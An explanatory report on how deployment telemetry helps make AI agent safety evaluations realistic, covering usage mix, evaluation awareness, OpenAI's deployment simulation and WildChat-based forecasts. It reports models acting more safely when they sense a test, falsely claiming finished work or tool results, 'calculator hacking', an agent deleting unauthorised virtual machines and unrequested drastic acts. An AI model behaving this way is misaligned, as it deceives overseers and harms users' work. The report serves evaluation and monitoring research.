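# Access to deployment telemetry for third-party evaluators of AI agent safety

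## What is deployment telemetry, and why do agent safety tests need it?

Deployment telemetry is the records that an AI developer keeps of how people use its system after release: conversations, tool calls, permissions, timings, errors and sometimes outcomes. Developers collect it to keep the product running, to catch abuse and, where users allow it, to train new models. It also matters for safety testing, which measures how often a system misbehaves under test conditions. That rate applies to real use only if the test conditions are similar enough. Researchers call this similarity realism, meaning how well a test's tasks, environment, state and history match those of real use. Telemetry is the most direct evidence of real use, but outsiders mostly cannot see it.

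The difficulty is greatest with agents. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can plan and act in complex environments with limited human input. In practice, an agent is a language model inside a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory. The model proposes an action, such as running a shell command or editing a file, and the harness carries it out and returns the result. This loop repeats, sometimes for thousands of steps. A trajectory is the full record of one run, including the instructions, reasoning, tool calls and final output.

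*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) points out that testing an unreleased agent on real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. An agent given a real database, for example, might delete it. So evaluators build a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do no real damage. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents in company settings, compares the environments that existing safety tests use. Some simulate the tools inside a single program, others run real services in containers or virtual machines, and a few use real online services. One of the larger suites, LinuxArena, has 20 production-like environments and 1,671 main tasks.

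An evaluator can use such a suite to compute an unsafe-action rate, the fraction of sessions in which the agent does something unsafe. Most benchmarks report a success rate instead. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of two coding agents that get the same pass/fail score because both fail a task, although one makes a syntax error and the other deletes an entire Git branch.

### One session and its records

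Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a convenient example because its documentation lists the events it logs. Suppose a programmer asks the agent to repair a failing test in a company's billing code. *Monitoring*, Anthropic's guide for organisations that run the tool, describes what such a session logs. The first event records the prompt's time and length and, by default, redacts its text. An identifier links every later event to that prompt, so an analyst can reconstruct the actions that followed. For each call to the model, the log records the model's name, the duration, the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and an estimated cost.

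Suppose the agent then tries to read a configuration file that does not exist. The tool event records the tool's name, its running time, the failure and an error category such as "Error:ENOENT", the operating system's code for a missing file. The log also records each permission decision, distinguishing between a one-time approval, a standing approval, a refusal, a prompt the user dismissed without answering, and a decision applied automatically by a setting. After the fourth request, our programmer loses patience and switches to a mode that accepts edits automatically. Anthropic logs that change too, with the old mode and the new. The change matters for safety because nobody is approving the edits any more.

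If the work runs long, the harness compacts the conversation by summarizing earlier turns to fit within the limited amount of text the model can process at once. It also logs the approximate token count before and after. An instruction given two hours earlier to leave the customer table alone may be lost in the summary, and a test that starts every run with an empty history cannot reveal that problem.

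The records contain the least information about the repository and the outcome of the agent's work. Counters track lines added and removed, commits and pull requests, and detailed logging, when turned on, also records the identifier of each successful commit. But a commit is poor evidence that the repair was right. The records include file contents only where the agent read or wrote them in the conversation, and the rest stays on the programmer's disk. This is a serious gap for anyone building a test, because the repository is most of the environment in which the agent acts.

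### Who holds the records

These records are held in several places. The event stream just described goes to a collector that the business customer runs. Anthropic has a separate operational stream, which covers latency, reliability and usage patterns but excludes code and file paths, according to its *Data usage*. Vendors often use "telemetry" to mean only this operational stream. In the wider sense, deployment telemetry also includes the conversations, which reach Anthropic because the model normally runs on its servers.

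How long Anthropic keeps a session depends on the account. It keeps consumer sessions for five years if the user allows their use in improving models, and for 30 days otherwise. Business sessions are kept for 30 days as standard, though some enterprise customers have arranged for Anthropic to retain nothing. Even then, Anthropic may keep a session for up to two years if it is flagged for a policy violation, and it requires retention by default for its Fable models.

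Customers can end up with a longer archive than the developer. Claude Code keeps plaintext transcripts on the user's machine for 30 days by default. If a business uses Anthropic's compliance interface, the stored copies of those transcripts last six years unless the business sets another period, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

Many companies also buy access to models through cloud providers. By default, Claude Code does not send Anthropic operational metrics or error reports from sessions on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's model services. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers one mode in which it keeps prompts and outputs for human review inside its own boundary, and another in which it shares them with the model's developer. InfoQ (2026) reported in June that AWS recommended separate projects with sharing switched on for Claude Fable 5, while production workloads stayed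 under zero retention. AWS now labels the sharing mode "legacy".

Even the developer therefore sees an unrepresentative sample of use. Businesses with the strictest data rules are the most likely to be missing from it, and they may well run agents differently from hobbyists. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI based their main forecasts on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, which excluded enterprise customers, programmatic access and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

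Third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside the developer that test its models, usually start with none of these records. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites work by three of them: METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. OpenAI says that METR and Apollo have had access to its models' reasoning traces since GPT-5, but those traces come from test runs and contain no information about how customers use the product.

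### The error of mix

The usage distribution is how often each kind of task, tool, permission setting and history occurs in real use. It enters the unsafe rate through simple arithmetic. Sort all sessions into kinds, and let *p* be a kind's share of real use and *r* the fraction of its sessions that go wrong. The deployed unsafe rate *R* is then the sum over all kinds:

*R* = *p*₁*r*₁ + *p*₂*r*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*r*ₙ

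A test suite computes the same sum with its own shares, *q*, in place of the real ones. Those shares usually reflect which tasks were easy to build or looked dangerous, rather than any attempt to match the real ones.

Suppose a coding agent has two kinds of session. Short supervised edits make up 95% of sessions, and 0.1% of them are unsafe. Long unattended runs make up the other 5%, and 4% of them are unsafe. In 100,000 sessions, that gives 95 unsafe edits and 200 unsafe runs, or 295 in all.

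| Sessions counted | Share of long unattended runs | Unsafe rate | Compared with real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5% | 0.295% | – |
| Suite split half and half | 50% | 2.05% | about 7 times too high |
| Suite of short edits only | 0% | 0.1% | about 3 times too low |

Both suites measured every session correctly. Given the real shares, the evaluator with the half-and-half suite can multiply 0.1% by 0.95 and 4% by 0.05, then add the results to get the overall rate of 0.295%. Reweighting works only for the kinds of session a suite covers, so the evaluator who tested only short edits can't do the same. The shares show this evaluator that the suite misses 5% of use, but they have no rate for that 5% and must build some long tasks to measure it.

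Published test suites may have gaps of this kind. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that current benchmarks concentrate on triggered attacks and omit ordinary ambiguity, where there is no attack and the user has only been vague, and that most failures arise from such ambiguity. If that is right, many suites give no weight to the kind of session that produces the most failures. Checking this for a particular product requires that product's records.

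Stress tests are deliberately unrepresentative because they are meant to find rare disasters. Williams and colleagues say these tests remain necessary, since a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not turn up in a replay of one million. A skewed test can still produce an accurate forecast if its results are reweighted to match real usage. With 1,000 sessions, the half-and-half suite above contains 500 long runs and yields about 20 unsafe ones to study. A suite with realistic proportions would contain 50 long runs and yield about two, far too few to estimate a rate from. For rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of skewed sampling with a later correction. The correction requires the real proportions of long and short runs, which the developer can estimate but an outsider generally has to guess.

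The shares also go out of date. If long unattended runs rise from 5% to 10% of use, the unsafe rate in the example rises from 0.295% to 0.49% with no change in the model. Williams and colleagues list new applications, new third-party tools, world events and seasonal habits among the things that shift usage.

### The error inside each kind

Now suppose the evaluator has the exact shares, but the long runs in the suite look fake. The repository has six tidy files and an empty history, so the model infers that it is in a test and behaves more safely. It goes wrong in 1% of these runs instead of 4%. The reweighted figure is 0.145%, about half the true rate. Adjusting the shares can't correct this error, because the test data doesn't reflect the 4% rate.

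Writing *m* for the rate that the test measures in a kind, the total error splits into two sums over the kinds:

test result − *R* = Σ (*q* − *p*) × *r* + Σ *q* × (*m* − *r*)

The first sum is the error from the suite's mix, and it is zero when the suite's shares match the real ones. The second is the error within each kind. The two can have opposite signs and partly cancel, so correcting only one may not make the estimate more accurate. In the example, the half-and-half suite with well-behaved long runs gives a rate of 0.55%, nearly twice the true rate. Correcting only its shares turns this overestimate into an underestimate of about the same size.

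Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It belongs to the second sum because it changes how the model acts within a given kind of session. In some audits, models say they suspect a test in around a fifth of runs. The same error can also arise without suspicion. *RT-Safe* (2026) tested embodied agents, which move through a simulated physical space, on 288 pairings of model and task. It ran each pairing twice from the same starting configuration, once with the world frozen while the model decided and once with the world still moving. In the frozen runs, moving actors could not touch the agent while the model was deciding. In the real-time runs, such contacts averaged about 34 per episode and made up roughly 84% of all collisions. The tasks and their proportions were identical, so the whole difference came from the environment.

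*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) isolated the environment in a similar way for coding agents. It used Petri, an auditing tool in which a second model invents the scenario and the tool responses. Petri re-created 50 real Claude Code sessions from their opening messages, and the model under test judged which of the two transcripts looked more like real use. Indistinguishable re-creations would win half the time. For two of the Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, re-creations made with the best single technique won less than 20% of the time, even though the task came from a real user. No human checked the model's judgements, and a model that can spot a fake when asked may not notice it unprompted. The win rate also doesn't measure how often a model acts unsafely. Still, the mix of tasks can't easily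 explain the gap, because it remained when the task was held fixed.

Evaluators also cannot assume that fake-looking tests always err in the same direction. When Ahlqvist and colleagues made their audits more realistic, a general score for concerning behaviour rose for three of the four models and fell for GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's earlier score came from drastic acts that nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator. These acts followed scenarios that combined documented wrongdoing with a blunt order to stand down and no human to turn to, a situation the realistic versions never set up. Sonnet 4.6 refused when the harm was announced openly, but went along more often when the harm was part of routine work. A single correction factor for unrealistic tests would therefore have been wrong for at least one of these models.

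Williams and colleagues measured both errors for one system. Their method keeps the opening part of a past conversation, the prefix, and has a newer model write the next reply. To measure the environment error, they ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment and compared the results with what it actually did there. To measure the error from changed usage, they used prefixes from the GPT-5.2 deployment instead. The environment accounted for most of the largest misses; without it, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The error from changed usage could be larger for an outside evaluator who writes a test suite by hand. The GPT-5.2 prefixes came from real traffic on the same product one release earlier, so the mix of usage had little time to change, while a handwritten suite isn't drawn from real traffic.

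### What each error requires

Correcting a test suite's mix of sessions requires counts that show what fraction of sessions run unattended, with which tools and for how long. Evaluators can use these counts without reading any conversations, but the categories must be fine enough. If "long unattended run" includes both throwaway projects and sessions with live production credentials, a suite can match the share of long runs exactly and still produce a badly wrong estimate of the rate.

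To reduce the error within each kind, test builders need the content of sessions, or at least a detailed description of it. They need to know what a repository looks like after an agent has worked on it for three hours, how users phrase a hurried request, and what a flaky service returns when it fails. Without this information, whether a test is plausible is a matter of opinion. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), a study of agents that meet unexpected changes in a command-line environment, scores each change on whether it could arise in practice and, separately, on how faithfully the test reproduces it. A language model assigned the scores using the task instruction, a specification of the change and the altered files, but no usage records.

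Researchers also use real sessions to measure the gap. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared their audits with public chat transcripts and with 20 Claude Code sessions from fellows of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a research training organisation. The fellows donated their transcripts for internal use only, so the study's public materials do not include them.

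## How do developers use their own logs to make tests realistic?

A developer has far more real sessions than the 20 that the fellows donated, and OpenAI turns its own into tests. It uses the replay method described above, which it calls deployment simulation, to predict how an unreleased model will behave. Three OpenAI researchers described a forerunner, "production evaluations", in December 2025. OpenAI piloted the idea on GPT-5.4 shortly before releasing it in March 2026. Williams and colleagues published the full method in June, with forecasts that they could check against GPT-5.4's real behaviour.

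### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose people are still using GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT, and OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave there. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations. For each message, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message, called the prefix, and discards the rest. If a user asked four questions about a household budget and OpenAI picks the fourth, GPT-5.4 receives all four questions and GPT-5.2's first three answers. GPT-5.4 then writes the fourth answer.

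A random sample of conversations includes common and rare requests in roughly the proportions of real use. This removes most of the error in a test suite's mix of sessions, and OpenAI doesn't have to sort conversations into types or estimate the share of each.

Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for unlisted misbehaviour, and the researchers add anything important to the list of known types. For each type, they write and then freeze instructions for a grader, a model that labels each reply as showing the behaviour or not. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast. After release, the same graders label real GPT-5.4 conversations. The instructions stay frozen because a stricter grader after release would make the new model look worse even if its behaviour matched the forecast.

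The simulation stops after one reply, so it misses what happens when users adapt to the new model. Williams and colleagues tried several turns in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in the estimates. Stopping after one reply may hurt the audit more, because the auditor never sees the user's reaction. In earlier work on real ChatGPT conversations, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood worsened and then assess whether ChatGPT had caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. One user ambiguously asked for an Excel macro to delete some data, ran it, and complained that it had deleted everything. Sheahan notes that the fault would have been hard to detect without the complaint. In a simulation nobody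 runs the macro, so the auditor has to spot the problem in the code.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main study used 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. Software had removed identifying details from them. About 700,000 are real GPT-5.4 conversations from a two-week window after its release, which the researchers used to check the forecasts for that model.

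The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or harm to the user, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as a model claiming to have finished work it never did. For these nine, the grader also read the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers. The researchers finalized the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, though after a late revision to the pipeline. They reconstructed the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight.

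The main measure is multiplicative error, the factor by which a predicted rate differs from the observed one, in either direction. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 both have an error of 1.5. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the method, reports a median error of 1.5 across the releases.

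An error of 1.5 is small compared with the spread of the rates, which ran from about 2 to more than 300 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4. It is less impressive compared with the changes between models, since nine of the 20 rates moved by less than that from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. A fair test therefore has to compare simulation with simpler ways of predicting the rates.

OpenAI already had a collection of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, which it calls Challenging Prompts. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average use. The rates can still suggest whether a new model is better or worse than the last. In 13 cases where a real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

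Three of the older prompts' six misses concerned extremism. None of the releases compared gave an unsafe answer to those prompts, so their scores were always tied, even though the real rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The prompts had become too easy to show the change. Nine of the 13 cases come from the forecasts reconstructed in hindsight. When all 27 cases are counted, including those where the rate hardly moved, the gap narrows to 20 correct against 16.

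### The failed comparison with last time's rates

Assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one takes even less work. Williams and colleagues preregistered the claim that simulation would beat this assumption, which means they publicly committed to the claim and its test before seeing the results. The data did not support the claim (p = 0.66). If simulation were no better than the assumption, a result at least as favourable to simulation would occur about two times in three.

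A few of the behaviours show why. All figures are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast of false claims about tools was very accurate, whereas GPT-5.2's rate would have missed a threefold rise. For the last three rows, GPT-5.2's rate was the better predictor. In calculator hacking, first seen in GPT-5.1, the model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Simulation under-predicted this behavior 21-fold, while GPT-5.2's rate would have been off by a factor of about three.

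The preregistered test scored each forecast *p* against the observed share *f* of replies showing the behaviour:

score = −[*f* ln *p* + (1 − *f*) ln(1 − *p*)]

Lower scores are better, and a miss by a given factor raises the score more when the behaviour is common. The miss on fabricated facts therefore raised simulation's score more than the miss on calculator hacking, even though it was only by a factor of 2.5. Simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but those two misses outweighed its success with tool claims and left it slightly worse on average.

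Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed between the two models, so the old rate was often already a good prediction of the new one. Simulation came closer than the old rate for eight of the 11 behaviours that changed by at least 1.5 times, and for three of the other nine. This is a reasonable defence, since a developer mostly wants warning of large changes. But nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot, so a developer can't choose to trust the simulation only for those.

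There is less evidence for the audit. It would have found calculator hacking before release if run on a simulation of GPT-5.1, but that is only one behaviour, fairly common and already known to the researchers. For GPT-5.4, they found no new type of behaviour in real conversations. Assuming the audit catches any new behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample, they ruled out new types more common than about 3 in 100,000. OpenAI says the lowest rate it can measure for any behaviour is about 1 in 200,000 messages.

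### Where the errors came from

The largest misses came mostly from the environment, as Williams and colleagues found when they ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment. Call the result of that run the matched rate. Then:

forecast ÷ real rate = (matched rate ÷ real rate) × (forecast ÷ matched rate)

The first factor is the environment error, because the model and the mix of prefixes are the same on both sides. The second factor is the prefix error, because only the source of the prefixes differs.

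Calculator hacking was mainly an environment error. Williams and colleagues suspect that such errors arose mainly because their software pipeline generated replies differently from the one that serves ChatGPT's users, a problem they say they have since fixed. Calculator hacking involves misusing the browser tool, so it could plausibly be sensitive to small differences in how the model receives that tool.

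The prefix error may be harder to remove. A typical behaviour's rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between models, although OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's standing instructions during those weeks. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period to smooth out seasonal changes in usage, but they now think the most recent ones might have worked better.

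Later results suggest that the environment has improved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports a simulation of GPT-5.5, which had already been released, on its own prefixes. The median error was 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for deception and similar misbehaviour, though several errors in the second group were too large to be noise. OpenAI also says it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the pipeline.

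OpenAI now compares two simulations with each other. If the pipeline understates harassment by the same factor for the old model and the new one, the factor cancels out of the ratio between their simulated rates. Williams and colleagues report simulated harassment rates of 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Applying that ratio to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of about 54 for GPT-5.4, much closer to the real rate of 63.4 than the raw forecast of 36.5. For non-violent wrongdoing, however, the same calculation makes the forecast worse, changing it from 12.0 to about 8, against a real rate of 11.4.

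This comparison predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, would produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and about 30% fewer false claims of finished work. OpenAI used a significance threshold of 0.1 without correcting for the number of comparisons, so about one in ten would pass by chance even if nothing had changed. The simulation also produced no calculator hacking, which is encouraging, but less so because the pipeline had once missed most of it.

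### Whether the model can tell

Real prefixes also make a test harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 finished transcripts and asked whether each came from ordinary use or from an evaluation. It classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For conventional test suites, which ranged from mathematics problems to scenarios designed to tempt a model into scheming, the figure was 99 to 100%. The clues were often crude, such as exam-style wording or a request for a file called "solution.py". In many of the real conversations it mistook for tests, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

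This match is partly due to the method. A simulated conversation differs from a real one only in its final reply, so the detector's input is mostly genuine text in both cases. The result is useful because it shows that regenerating the reply adds few clues that a conversation is simulated, but it would be surprising if GPT-5.2 had flagged the genuine text before it.

GPT-5.2 classified every transcript from SWE-Bench, a public set of software repair tasks, as a test. But its reasoning during those tasks contained no mention of an alignment test, which checks for unwanted motives or conduct. The researchers therefore had monitors search its chain of thought for mentions of alignment tests and for metagaming, meaning any reasoning about how others will oversee or score the model's work.

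| Measure for GPT-5.2 | Real use | Simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The last two measures are more relevant to a safety forecast because they concern thoughts that could change what the model does. The monitors judged that such reasoning affected decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulations. Simulation slightly understates both measures, but the difference is small compared with the gap to conventional alignment tests.

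### Imitating an agent's tools

All of these figures are for chat. Agents are harder to simulate because each step depends on what the last tool returned, and a single run of Codex can involve hundreds of tool calls. To avoid running an unreleased model on live systems, Williams and colleagues used a second model to imitate the tools. When the agent tries to list a directory or query a service, the second model writes a simulated response.

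The researchers used about 120,000 coding trajectories from OpenAI's own employees, all from sessions where they had the complete state of the code. GPT-5.4 had produced the original trajectories. The candidate model, GPT-5.5, took over for the final turn, while GPT-5.4 simulated the tools' outputs. Without help, the simulator had to invent every file listing and error message, so the researchers gave it four aids.

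The first was the original trajectory. If GPT-5.5 made the same call as GPT-5.4, the simulator could return the recorded answer, and if the call was similar, it could adapt one. The trajectory also records accidents, such as a brief service outage, and the researchers note that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. The trajectory becomes less useful as the new model's actions diverge from the old one's.

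The simulator also received a sealed container holding the codebase as it stood at the time of the session, including files the programmer had not yet put under version control. It could run many commands there and return their actual output. For calls that reached beyond the code, it could search a database of past tool calls and responses from other sessions, and it could query network services through read-only connections.

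To measure the effect, the researchers showed a discriminator, another copy of GPT-5.4, the shared prefix with one real and one simulated ending, and asked it to choose the real one. Without the aids, it chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four, that rose to 49.5%, close to chance. Each aid helped on its own, and the gains appeared to add up. The researchers also revised the instructions for both the simulator and the discriminator over eight rounds, so the simulator was not simply tuned against a fixed discriminator.

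That 49.5% depends on which model is judging. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports that simulated runs of GPT-5.6 Sol passed as real 42% of the time when Sol was the judge. The runs had changed as well as the judge, so the drop can't be attributed to the judge alone. Still, a simulation that passes with one generation of models may need improvement for the next. A discriminator's score also doesn't directly measure misbehaviour. To measure that, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 against its own internal sessions and found rates of misaligned behaviour similar to the real ones ("just about, within error bars", in OpenAI's words).

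### Who could supply the four aids

OpenAI had all four aids because its own staff were the users, and it owned the agent's logs, the code and the internal services. A developer may not have access to all of these for a customer's session, and an outside evaluator may not even have the logs.

| Aid | Developer, for its own staff | Developer, for a customer's session | Outside evaluator without logs |
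|---|---|---|---|
| Original trajectory | Yes | Yes, if it kept the session | No |
| Code as it stood at the time | Yes | Only what the agent read or wrote | Public repositories, without unrecorded files |
| Past tool calls and responses | Yes | Yes | Only from its own test runs |
| Read-only services | Yes | Only with the customer's permission | Public services |

Only the developer, or a customer who kept a copy, can supply the original trajectory. The developer also has a large advantage in the database of tool responses, since an evaluator's own runs would only show how tools respond to the evaluator's tasks. But most business customers' code is on their own machines, so OpenAI would struggle to repeat this experiment on their Codex sessions. The near-perfect score therefore applies to the sessions that were easiest to reconstruct, and is an upper estimate of what a developer could do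 for its agents in general.

### Forecasts for coding agents

OpenAI has used these simulations to forecast the behaviour of three models inside the company. A monitor rates the severity of each final turn from 0 to 4. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4, with almost all of the increase at low severity. Some of the increase came from GPT-5.5 treating existing work as its own, or changing things when the user had only asked a question. Level 3 behaviour occurred in 0.01% of cases for both models, and nothing reached level 4.

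The forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol included more level 3 actions than the one for GPT-5.5. These are actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one real session, a user authorised Sol to delete three named virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, picked three others without asking, and removed work from those. OpenAI says its monitoring of real internal use showed an increase similar in size to the forecast. This is the closest thing to a confirmed forecast for agents, though OpenAI gives no figures for the comparison. Some of the prefixes also came from staff using an almost finished version of Sol, so the simulation already contained some of the traffic it was meant to predict.

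For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks and found roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as for Sol. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less monitorable than Sol, meaning that it is harder for other models to detect misbehaviour from Astra's reasoning. OpenAI's earlier agent simulations relied on monitors that read the chain of thought. If the Astra simulation did too, there could be fewer flags partly because Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor.

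A monitor may also underrate new kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI tested its monitor for GPT-5.5 on real transcripts of serious misbehaviour after deleting the relevant category from the monitor's instructions. The monitor rated 95% of them at level 2 or above, but fewer than half at level 3. OpenAI's human reviewers mostly looked at levels 3 and 4, so they could have missed many serious cases that the monitor detected but rated too low.

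### Other uses of real sessions

Developers can also use logs to build deliberately difficult tests. After incidents with a long-running agent, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built adversarial tests from the failures it had observed. It says that models that improved on these tests also behaved more safely in use. Such tests can check whether a fix worked but, like Challenging Prompts, they cannot directly predict how often the failure will occur.

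The closest comparison outside OpenAI is the work by Ahlqvist and colleagues, whose auditing tool had to invent files and tool responses when it re-created Claude Code sessions. With the best single technique, its win rate was under 20% for two of the Claude models, not far above the 11.6% that OpenAI's simulator reached without its four aids. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the two studies used different judges and sessions, but it is consistent with OpenAI's finding that a capable model simulating tools needs records of the real environment to be convincing.

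OpenAI's accuracy figures may not hold for Claude or Gemini, whose users and tools differ. Another developer could find out by following the same steps with its own logs, including the check after release. An outside evaluator could follow most of the steps with public conversations, with some loss of accuracy, but couldn't do the check after release because it needs real rates that only the developer can measure.

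## How close can outside evaluators get with public data?

An outside evaluator can't check a forecast against the rates in a developer's logs, but OpenAI has done this for forecasts from one public dataset, WildChat. It replayed WildChat conversations with its own recent models, then compared the results with what the same models had done in ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues report the test for three models, and *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extends it to five.

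WildChat contains one million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. It offered free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and demos, to users who agreed to the release of their chats with identifying details removed. People who knew that strangers could read their chats may have avoided sensitive subjects, and Hugging Face visitors were probably more technical than most ChatGPT users. The conversations are also short. In OpenAI's sample, about two thirds had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

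OpenAI drew about 100,000 WildChat conversations at random and had each recent model rewrite the final reply, whereas other researchers had picked out difficult prompts to build benchmarks. In a sample this large, a failure that occurs in 3 of every 100,000 replies has a 95% chance of turning up at least once.

### How accurate the WildChat forecasts were

Williams and colleagues report that forecasts from public WildChat conversations missed the real rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. That is a modest loss of accuracy, given that the WildChat data was two to three years out of date.

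WildChat was less useful for choosing between models. Predictions based on it about which of two models would behave better were correct 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An evaluator using it to judge which model produces more harassment, for example, should expect to be wrong in about one comparison in three.

The figures in the companion post look worse. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, and that forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.65. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 for forecasts from private conversations.

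Sheahan and Carroll attribute the differences between the publications to the post's additional models, o3 and GPT-5. The post also covers 19 behaviours rather than the paper's 20, because it leaves out evaluation awareness and sexual content involving minors and adds biological risk.

But most of the apparent gap arises because the two publications report different statistics. The average miss is a factor of 2.44, while only one forecast in 20 misses by more than a factor of 11. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 95% limit of 11 implies that half of them are below about 2.3, so the two publications describe roughly the same accuracy. The limit matters more than the average for a release decision, because it means that when the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the real rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 110.

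The post's results are better for faults peculiar to one model. WildChat's conversations predate calculator hacking, but GPT-5.1 showed the behaviour on them at a rate similar to that in real use. For each behaviour, Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the models by their WildChat rates and by their real rates. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.57, so the WildChat rates partly reflect differences between models, not just how provocative the prompts are.

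An outsider would probably do worse than these figures suggest. OpenAI measured the WildChat replies with the same full safety system as its production traffic. Someone who calls the model through a public interface doesn't get ChatGPT's exact setup, and such differences caused OpenAI's own largest errors. Williams and colleagues also warn that WildChat, which came from older ChatGPT models, may predict the behavior of OpenAI's models better than that of competitors' models. They ask other developers to test public datasets against their own logs.

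### The large errors for agent-like behaviour

Sheahan and Carroll picked out six behaviours as most relevant to agents: misrepresenting finished work, promising background work, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. The forecast errors for these six were about 37 times larger than for the others.

Most likely, a few enormous misses inflate the 37-fold gap between averages, while most of the agent-related forecasts were much closer. An error factor can't be smaller than 1, so the gap would put the average for the six behaviours at 37 or more. But 95% of all the forecasts were within a factor of 11, and the post gives an average of only 3.6 for the eight misalignment behaviours, which include all six. These figures can't all use the same kind of average. An outsider, however, couldn't tell which forecasts were the bad ones.

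Even this comparison doesn't test how well WildChat predicts the behavior of dedicated agents, because the real rates came from ChatGPT, where agentic conversations are far less common than in Codex. WildChat consists mostly of short chats and has none of the long sequences of tool use found in a coding agent's history. It is unlikely to predict how often such an agent deletes the wrong files, and neither publication tries to show that it can.

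### Grading without the chain of thought

Outside evaluators usually see a model's replies and tool calls but not its raw chain of thought, which limits what they can grade. For example, OpenAI counts a reply as "fabricated facts" if the model presents something as true after its reasoning has indicated otherwise. A grader who sees only the reply can establish that the claim is false, but not what the model's reasoning had indicated.

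To measure the effect of leaving out the reasoning, OpenAI graded the WildChat replies again without it. In the paper, the average error for the misalignment behaviours rose from 2.5 to 3.1. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.115), but with so few behaviours the test could easily have missed a real increase. In the post, which covers more models, the error rose from 3.6 to 4.0.

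For concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled, a larger loss of accuracy than the averages suggest. This makes sense because the grader has to judge how sure the model was. The harmful-content graders never used the chain of thought, so an outside evaluator loses nothing there. An evaluator without the chain of thought can still estimate many rates, but should be wary of any that depend on what the model knew or intended.

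### Ranking models from several developers

A public dataset also lets one evaluator test competing companies' models on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 10,000 WildChat prompts and 15 models from four developers. Because the companies define acceptable content differently, the researchers dropped OpenAI's list of behaviours and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned.

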